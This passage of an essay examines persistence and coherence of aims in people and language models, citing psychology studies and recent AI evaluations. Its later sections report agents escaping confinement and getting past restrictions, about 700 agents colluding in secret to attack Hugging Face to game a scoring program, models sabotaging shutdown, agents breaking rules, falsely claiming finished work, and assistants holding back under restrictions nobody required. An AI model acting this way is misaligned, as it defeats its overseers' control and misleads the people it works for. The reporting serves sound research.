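*P(outcome | c, s)* is the probability of an outcome if the person applies that much control. We multiply it by the value of the outcome, add up the results for all possible outcomes, and subtract the cost of the control. The brain picks the option with the highest total. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, does this calculation.

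For example, suppose someone has a 0.5 chance of solving a puzzle without concentrating and a 0.8 chance if she concentrates, and that the effort of concentrating is as bad for her as losing $2. If the prize is $10, concentrating is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and not concentrating is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she concentrates. If the prize is $4, concentrating is worth 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2 and not concentrating is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she doesn't. A psychologist who watched her only when the prize was $4 might conclude that she had poor willpower, although she has the same brain in both cases.

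Effort pays when the prize is bigger than its cost divided by the improvement it brings, which here is 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. Changing the other numbers gives different thresholds:

| Situation | Chance of success without effort | Chance with effort | Cost of effort | Smallest prize worth the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6.7 |
| She is tired | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 13.3 |
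| Her effort achieves more | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 |
| She finds the puzzle easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2 | 40 |

When she is tired, she won't concentrate for a prize of 10 but will for 20. Baumeister found the same pattern when he paid depleted people to do well. The formula can therefore represent fatigue by giving effort more weight against the prize, without assuming that she has run out of anything.

Two of the rows show that extra ability could make her either more or less willing to try. If being cleverer makes her effort more productive, smaller prizes become worth trying for, but if it makes the puzzle easy, she has less reason to try. So the formula doesn't predict that cleverer people will generally have more willpower.

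The theory's account of cost is weak. It assumes that control has a cost without settling why, though Kurzban's model offers one explanation. It is also circular if our only evidence of a person's cost is that she gave up, because that cost then can't explain why she gave up. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (2013), Andrew Westbrook, Daria Kester and Todd Braver measured this cost separately. They offered people a choice between a demanding memory task for more money and an easy one for less, and adjusted the amounts until people had no preference. The difference in pay at that point measured the cost of the extra effort, and it rose as the task became more demanding.

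### Do cleverer people have more self-control?

More intelligent people tend to be modestly more patient. Researchers often measure patience by asking people to choose between rewards such as $50 now and $80 in a month. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray (2008) pooled 24 such studies in *Delay Discounting and Intelligence* and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and how steeply people discount later rewards. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. At −0.23, if both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more patient about 57% of the time.

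Ratings of children's behaviour give a stronger link. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011), in *A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety*, followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, and found a correlation of 0.44 between childhood self-control and IQ. The correlation may be partly due to the adults who did the ratings, since they may have mistaken quick children for disciplined ones. Self-control still predicted how people's lives turned out after the researchers controlled for IQ and social class, so it can't just be intelligence.

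Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman (2005) compared self-discipline with IQ in *Self-Discipline Outdoes IQ in Predicting Academic Performance of Adolescents*. Among 164 American eighth-graders, self-discipline correlated 0.67 with final grades, and IQ correlated 0.32. The school selected its pupils, which narrows the range of IQ and probably understates its importance. But if willpower were simply a product of intelligence, it should not have predicted grades better than intelligence did.

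Correlations also don't show whether capacity causes patience. Clever children may grow up in richer families, where promises of a later reward are more reliable. A better test is to reduce a person's capacity and see whether they become less patient. John Hinson, Tina Jameson and Paul Whitney did this in *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory* (2003) by giving people something to remember while they chose between sooner and later rewards. This seemed to make people more impatient. But when Ana Franco-Watkins, Harold Pashler and Timothy Rickard (2006) reanalysed the data, they found that the choices were better explained by people answering more randomly than by greater impatience. People apparently still wanted the same thing but got worse at finding it, like the lamp robot with a slower computer.

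### Bargaining with later selves

None of these accounts quite explains the person who sincerely decides on Sunday to study on Friday night, goes out on Friday, and regrets it on Saturday. The psychiatrist George Ainslie made this puzzle central to his theory of willpower, which he set out in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He argues that people and animals mark down delayed rewards along a hyperbola:

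*V = A / (1 + kD)*

*A* is the value of the reward when it arrives, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose a student has a test every Monday. Going out on Friday is worth 30 to her that evening, and the good mark she gets if she stays in is worth 100 on Monday. With *k* = 1 per day, on Sunday, five days before Friday, going out is worth 30/6 = 5 and the mark is worth 100/9, or about 11, so she plans to study. By Friday evening, going out is worth 30 and the mark only 100/4 = 25, so she goes out, although she has learned nothing new and is no less intelligent than she was on Sunday.

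Ainslie thinks of the Sunday student and the Friday student as two parties with partly conflicting interests. The Friday student has the advantage because she acts last. The outcome changes if she sees tonight's choice as a precedent and expects to repeat it every Friday, because she is then choosing between two series of rewards. Over four weeks, going out is now worth about 37 and studying about 44, so she stays in, even though going out tonight is as tempting as before.

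Ainslie sees willpower as this cooperation between a person's present and future selves, not as a separate inner strength. A student studies this Friday because a lapse would damage her confidence that she will study on later ones, much as two traders deal honestly because they expect to trade again. This also explains why people prefer strict rules to vague ones. "I don't go out before a test" is easy to check, whereas "I'll mostly study" lets her treat every Friday as an exception. But strict rules are rigid, and one lapse can end the cooperation altogether. In *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (2001), Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found some support for this mechanism. Students chose the larger, later reward more often when they were encouraged to link a choice with similar ones to come.

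Intelligence can help with this bargaining, since the student has to picture a month of Fridays. It can also help her find reasons to make an exception for this Friday, such as a friend's visit or a test that looks easy. That may be one reason the correlation between intelligence and patience is modest.

### Limits a computer need not share

Limited mental capacity explains why people have to choose what to concentrate on, and partly explains how much they achieve by concentrating. The value people place on a task explains better than capacity does why they give up on one task and persist with another of the same difficulty. Fatigue makes the same effort feel harder, but nobody has found a separate store of willpower that runs out.

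Much of what makes persistence hard for people, such as fatigue, need not affect a computer. But language models learned from text by people who do get tired and give up, so researchers have to measure whether the models try equally hard at everything. A computer also need not have Ainslie's problem. The rational planner described earlier multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor γ for every step of delay. If the student discounted this way, the values of going out and of studying would change in the same proportion as the days passed, so she would still prefer on Friday what she preferred on Sunday, and would not need to bargain with her later selves. A planner would discount hyperbolically only if an engineer designed it to or training happened to produce that behavior.

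Opportunity cost is harder for a machine to avoid. A data centre with 10,000 processors can't use the same ones for two jobs at once, although its owner can buy more, while a student is limited to one brain. The machine needn't find the work unpleasant, since its owner could limit how much computation each job gets instead.

Like the rational planner, a machine with an aim could stick to it without a struggle. But if finishing a job is worth only 4 to the machine and the puzzle's other numbers stay the same, it won't make the extra effort, however tireless it is.

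## Do more capable AI models try harder?

A language model doesn't get tired, but it might still do less than it could. We can't tell from a bad result alone whether the model lacked the ability or didn't use it, just as we can't tell from a failed exam whether the student didn't know the material or left after 20 minutes.

### A score for effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two. They measure goal-directedness, the degree to which a model uses its abilities towards a given goal, like this:

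*goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)*

Suppose the job is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 14 cm. A model that made full use of its skill at measuring blocks would reach 18 cm, but it reaches only 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.75. A weaker model measures so badly that it could reach 16 cm at best. If it does reach 16 cm, it scores (16 − 14)/(16 − 14) = 1, even though its tower is lower, because it made full use of the skill it had.

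The model's full ability is hard to measure because the model may never show it on the job itself. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting the job into parts and testing the model on each part alone. Their simulated world contains three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height.

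In the separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record how far off it is. They then add errors of that size to the true heights in the tower task and see which two blocks the model would have picked. They repeat this 10,000 times to get the average height the model could have reached.

The other main tasks were harder. In one, the model was given the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined everything, starting with blocks of unknown height. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

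Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, most often because they didn't measure enough. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to state the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each of them several times, and went ahead without doing so. More measurements would have helped, because a single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by 0.2 cm.

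Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it was the last stage of a longer task. A model's ability was a poor predictor of how much of that ability it used. The models ranked in much the same order from task to task, so effort seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model.

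Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller two-block towers when told to "really go for it" and lower ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it fell well short of what it could have done. Everitt and colleagues report this comparison for only one model on one task.

A model may score low because it is pursuing another goal, rather than because it is lazy. Companies may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that stops measuring is pursuing that goal instead, like the person who won't concentrate on a puzzle for a $4 prize. The score measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions.

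All eight models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tested models that reason at length before they act, but excluded them because these models often made up the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them. Such models do most of the demanding work in 2026, so we can't infer from these scores how hard current systems try. The scores do show that in at least one generation, more capable models didn't reliably try harder.

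### Lost, or not trying?

A model can also fail because it is mistaken about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model could see a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes.

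The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

The model could also be distracted. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with following its instructions.

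Arghal and colleagues also trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B. The reconstruction got about 70 percent of the squares right and placed the model and its goal roughly where they were. They then checked the model's wrong moves against this internal map. On average, 58 percent of them would have been right if the map had been accurate, which suggests that those mistakes came from a bad map rather than a lack of will.

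The figure probably overstates the effect of bad maps. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. And when the researchers changed the activity in any single layer of the network, the model's moves didn't change, so they haven't shown that it uses the map they found to choose its moves. But the experiment shows that we could easily mistake confusion for a lack of effort if we only watched what a model did.

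### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for 1,305 small tasks from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining computer code and low ones to tasks such as counting from one to a billion. When asked again, they gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.88.

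The ratings also matched what the models did. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. Reported motivation correlated between 0.33 and 0.41 with the grades another language model gave the finished work, and between 0.18 and 0.30 with the length of the answer, a crude measure of effort.

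The tasks differed in difficulty, so the models' doing better on the ones they liked doesn't show that they worked harder on them. No model can count to a billion in one answer, however motivated it is. The models' ratings of how well they had mastered a task, and how much they feared it, formed a single factor that correlated 0.80 with overall motivation. They may have reported more motivation for tasks they could do. Everitt and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by comparing each model's performance with its own ability.

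Nahum and colleagues got around the problem in another experiment by keeping the task the same and changing the sentence before it. They offered the model a reward of $1,000, threatened it with a loss, or told it that its effort would make no difference. The discouraging sentences reliably made the work worse. The encouraging ones raised the motivation that the models *reported*, but improved the work of only some models in some cases.

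Even the effect of discouragement could arise because companies train models to follow instructions. A model may treat "there is no point in trying hard" as a request for a short answer, without having lost interest in the task.

The models may also have learned how motivated to sound from text written by people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated 0.47 with these people's ratings for a person and 0.39 with their ratings for an AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. Nahum and colleagues don't claim that the models feel motivation.

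### Computation buys attempts

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each short piece of text it produces. If it writes out its reasoning before it answers, it can do more computation on the same problem, which lets it check a step, notice a mistake or try another method. In this sense, more processing power lets a model be more persistent, because a model allowed to write 100,000 words can make many more attempts than one limited to 100.

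*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models such as GPT-5.5 on 43 sets of questions that they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. They succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. With written reasoning and software tools, the best models can do tasks that take people hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reasoning.

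Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of fixing a bug each time it tries, and can check each attempt by running the program's tests. If the attempts are independent, its chance of fixing the bug rises from 10 percent with one attempt to 65 percent with ten and 96 percent with 30, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

But a model with a budget for 30 attempts won't necessarily use them. Nothing stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro from measuring the blocks again. Training by reward can change this. If a model earns a reward only when the bug is gone, many of the runs that training reinforces will be ones where it failed several times and kept trying. After enough training on long tasks, this becomes a habit. So a model needs computation during a task to be able to persist, but whether it does depends largely on its training.

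This complicates the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then finds the length of task at which an AI agent would succeed half the time, which it calls the agent's 50 percent time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon is not how long an agent can work by itself. A task that takes a person two hours may take an agent a fraction of that. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

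A task like that takes both skill and persistence, and the time horizon doesn't measure them separately. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of fixing a bug at each attempt but submits its work after one. Another has a 10 percent chance at each attempt but makes 22, so it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The second model would have the longer time horizon, although it is much less skilled. METR limits the time and the amount of text a model may use, and checks that the text limit was high enough. But if a model gives up with plenty of both left, METR counts a failure, just as it does when a model can't do the task.

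Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which is within the range that METR considers reliable. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. The models in the block-building tests had horizons of about an hour at most. Nobody has worked out how much of the growth since then comes from skill and how much from greater persistence.

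### Giving up too soon and carrying on too long

Newer tests measure persistence more directly and find that models fail in opposite ways. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), an agent must produce a set number of items, and a separate program checks each one. Agents stopped early, submitted the same item twice or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. Software that tracked their progress eliminated the duplicates in one kind of task and raised success to between 69 and 78 percent. The software helped the agents as a shopping list helps a forgetful person, without adding any willpower.

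*OptionWorld* (2026) tests assistants that manage someone's insurance, housing and work over many simulated days. The most common failures included not following up or retrying when the assistant could have. Assistants also held back because of restrictions the task didn't require. A person fails in much the same way when they don't call the insurer again because they have decided that one call is the limit.

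People tend to stay with a goal longer than they should. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared them with language models in a game about filling fishing nets, where a player can leave one net for another. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck with their nets about as much as people did, but the other models ranged from very persistent to very quick to switch. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched nets more often than the game required.

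More worryingly, agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard often pursue tasks they shouldn't. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested such agents on jobs that were unsafe, impossible or unclear, and found that they set out to do the job in 80.8 percent of cases on average. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, carried out the harmful or pointless action only about a fifth of the time, but this was because they often lacked the ability to finish. Models trained specifically to use computers were somewhat less likely to attempt such jobs than general-purpose ones.

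So a model's ability doesn't determine how persistent it is. The weaker models in these last tests were stubborn, but they did less damage because they lacked competence. A more capable model that was equally stubborn would do more damage.

### When agents pressed on past limits

A model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods showed both great ability and great persistence. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a technical restriction. When staff tried out the new model, it often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the area that OpenAI had confined it to.

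In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was instructed to report the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but under the challenge's public rules, entrants were supposed to post their results on a public website. The model followed the public rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked it. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

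The model took the aim of publishing its results from the rules of the challenge and put it above OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Long tasks can therefore be dangerous because they give a model more chances to get past a limit and more time to forget why the limit is there.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account, and it covers only that use of the model.

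Earlier in July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects. About 700 took part in the attack.

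The agents' apparent motive was oddly narrow. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. Their interest in the attack fell sharply after it revealed little of use about the program, although many of their runs had also ended by then.

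### A will of their own?

A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the attack, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. Most of what they did fits this explanation. They had a task and a score, and they pursued the score with great ingenuity. This behavior requires no goal beyond the one the test supplied, or at least the version of it they had learned in training, which was to get a pass.

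One finding fits less well. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would be useful to the group. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused. Some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, which was partly why they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

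Nobody had told the agents to help the group, so in a weak sense they had adopted a goal of their own. But this is very different from the self-direction Frankfurt had in mind. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents examined the goal of passing the test, found it unworthy and replaced it with a better one. Companies train models to be helpful, and the agents may have extended that helpfulness to one another. People do something similar when they lie to protect a colleague they met last week.

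Persistence does not fully explain the incident either. The investigators call one of the models involved, an internal one, highly persistent, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Without that information, "too much persistence" is more a description of what the agents did than an explanation of why they did it.

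In a simple experiment, researchers could tell agents midway through a similar project that their task was void and that all of them had passed. If the agents were only persisting in an assigned task, they should stop. If they carried on with the group's project anyway, it would be much more natural to say that they had a will of their own.

### When persistence resists correction

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that the persistence an agent needs for long projects can also make it dangerous. A persistent agent treats a broken link or a failed test as an obstacle and looks for a way around it. If it also treats a new instruction or a shutdown order as an obstacle, it will look for a way around that too. Chin concludes that designers should keep the persistence but make the agent treat human intervention as part of its goal.

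The argument doesn't require a desire to survive, and experiments by Palisade Research, which Chin describes, partly support it. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would lead to their being shut down. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it hadn't been told to allow one, and in 7 when it had. o3 seems to put finishing the problems first until someone makes clear that something else matters more.

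Other results are harder to explain in this way. xAI's Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown about 90 percent of the time even when the instructions said that allowing it took priority over everything else. Palisade also found that models resisted more when they learned that nobody would ever run them again. This shouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about the maths problems, since they stay unsolved whether the shutdown is temporary or permanent. Perhaps these models were repeating what AI characters do in stories, as the OpenLife agents may have done when their instructions described them as artificial life.

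Claude and Gemini models, by contrast, nearly always allowed the first version of the shutdown. Chin points out that such differences between companies suggest resistance comes from particular training choices and isn't inherent in language models. It also doesn't seem to come automatically with ability.

Experiments that switch persistence on and off give the clearest evidence that it can vary while ability stays the same. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes how to do this with ordinary software. The agent's standing instructions tell it to complete its work, and the user's message adds that it shouldn't stop until everything is done. If it stops early, an automatic notice sends it back to work, up to six times. The notice states that it isn't from the user, so the agent can't take it as permission to break a rule.

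Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models long tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a written rule, so the right choice was to leave the tasks unfinished. Adding persistence raised the share of cases in which the agents broke the rule from 29.2 to 58.3 percent, and this required no increase in their intelligence.

How often the agents broke rules depended heavily on how the user behaved. They kept breaking rules at a high rate when the user said nothing, agreed with everything or told them that they had the user's full trust. When the user asked for the reason behind each action before allowing the next, violations fell to about the level that Lee and colleagues had measured without added persistence.

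## Do more capable AI models have more coherent aims?

A persistent agent gets little done if its aims keep changing. A woman who decides to emigrate on Monday, to stay on Tuesday and to emigrate again on Wednesday may work hard at each plan but will never leave. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of aims. If it rises with ability, larger models may develop stable aims without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and their results seem at first to conflict.

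### Fitting a number to every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models a long series of choices between two outcomes. Their list of 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They required each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

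They then looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model prefers whichever outcome has the higher one. Real choices vary a little, so they gave each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number. Its centre, μ, is how much the model values the outcome on average, and its spread, σ, is how much that value varies. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

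*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

Φ turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and 2 becomes 98 percent. Suppose a parrot has a centre of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and a goldfish has a centre of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The centres differ by 0.6 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 73 percent of the time. A program adjusts all the centres and spreads to match the model's choices as closely as possible, and the researchers test the fitted values on choices they held back. No set of centres and spreads would predict the held-back choices of a model that answered at random.

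The fit improved steadily as models became more capable, and preference cycles became rarer. In such a cycle, a model might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Two of the eight ways to choose within three pairs form a cycle, so a model choosing at random would produce one a quarter of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 percent of the time.

Better comprehension may explain part of this improvement. A small model that loses track of the question and usually answers "A" will look indifferent once the researchers average its answers over both orders of the options, and near-ties easily form cycles. But Mazeika and colleagues also found signs of more organised preferences. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as a rational planner would. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from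 a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same method to test GPT-5.1 on 144 teaching scenarios. Only about 0.2 percent of the triples he sampled formed a cycle, and the utility function matched 93 percent of the choices. Many of these choices were probably easy, because he wrote versions of each scenario that followed, ignored or contradicted a teaching principle.

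GPT-4o also resembled Ainslie's student, whose plans for Friday night change as Friday gets closer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked it to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months, the value it gave the later sum fell along a hyperbola as the delay grew. This pattern was clearer in larger models. Training on human text may have taught the models to discount this way. The models never received any money, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would abandon its plans as the student does.

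### One step up the ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. Suppose a model prefers a good library for a town to a new bus route. It should also prefer an even better library to the bus route. If it chooses the bus route instead, its preferences form a cycle, since it also prefers the better library to the good one.

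The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder with seven levels. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that each level was better than the one below, which left 100 ladders. They then compared every level with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

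For each ladder and fixed statement, the result is a curve showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement at each of the seven levels. The curve passes if it never falls. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that passed. The average across all models and settings was 59.5 percent. Six models took the test both with and without written reasoning before each answer:

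| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning | Curves with a clear trend, without reasoning | Curves with a clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
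| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning also did better than the largest one without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply increase with scale, and that reasoning matters more.

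These scores make the models look less coherent than they are, because a single dip in the six steps fails the whole curve. GPT-5.4's 58.6 percent means that about four in ten of its curves had a dip, not that it got four in ten choices wrong. If dips happened independently, a chance of about 8.5 percent at each step would produce that score, and a chance of about 5 percent would produce GPT-5.4-Mini's 74.3 percent.

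However, a completely flat curve also passes. If a model answered "A" every time, each level would win half of its comparisons and the model would score 100 percent. The real models didn't always do this, since they picked the better of two levels of the same ladder at least 90 percent of the time. A coherent model can also produce a flat curve. If it always puts saving lives above libraries, it will reject the library at all seven levels, and the curve won't show whether it responds to improvements in libraries. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score and the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear trend.

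This weakens the case for reasoning. In all six models, fewer curves had a clear trend when reasoning was on, so part of the gain may have come from flatter curves. And the gain was large only in the GPT-5.4 family. It was about 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron-3-Super, while GLM-4.5 got worse by 9 points.

GPT-5.4-Mini had more curves with a clear trend than GPT-5.4, so flat curves don't explain why it beat the larger model. The result is decent evidence that a larger model can be less coherent than a smaller one from the same company. But it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because companies often train small models on the output of larger ones.

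### Several rankings in one model

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) develops a similar idea from an old puzzle about voting. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday. Ann ranks the beach first, then the mountains, then the city. Ben ranks the mountains first, then the city, then the beach. Cara ranks the city first, then the beach, then the mountains. By two votes to one, the beach beats the mountains, the mountains beat the city and the city beats the beach. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each friend's ranking is consistent.

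A language model might behave like this group if each answer came from one of several consistent rankings. Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. In the dilemmas, a runaway car had to kill one of two people. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

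They also applied a stricter test than looking for cycles. If a model picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. This follows if the model has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every item. Nearly every model broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can allow some of these violations, but it can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete.

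The number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices varied widely. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas took nearly five rankings, while describing Gemma 4 31B's took one for the dilemmas and about three for the jokes. Describing people's choices in the same dilemmas took two or three.

Chawla and colleagues suggest thinking of a model as a parliament of perspectives, though they claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings. These rankings need not all be competing sets of values. It took nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities had more people, but that question has a correct answer, so the extra rankings may only reflect a lack of knowledge.

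### Preferring something without working for it

Even a model with a single consistent ranking might do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and found that the utilities predicted 94 percent of held-back choices. They then entered the models in imaginary writing competitions. If the model's essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in one country. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the competition and low in the other.

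Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could have done better. Consequences could also affect the quality of the work, because models did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

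This affects how to interpret the most alarming preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test GPT-4o, but preferences between nationalities were among those that failed to motivate the models they did test. A person who said they preferred one charity but worked equally hard for any of them might care little which one benefited, or might have a professional habit of doing every job properly. Companies train models to be reliable in much the same way, so a preference that has little effect on a model's writing could still affect which of two people it decides to help.

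### When errors scatter

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, argued that the usual fear of AI assumes a machine that is not only superintelligent but also "supercoherent", pursuing one goal with great consistency. He pointed out that humans are the cleverest animals, yet their aims conflict and change. He asked separate groups of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. The things one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those another ranked as less coherent.

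Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this hypothesis into a measurement. They asked models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

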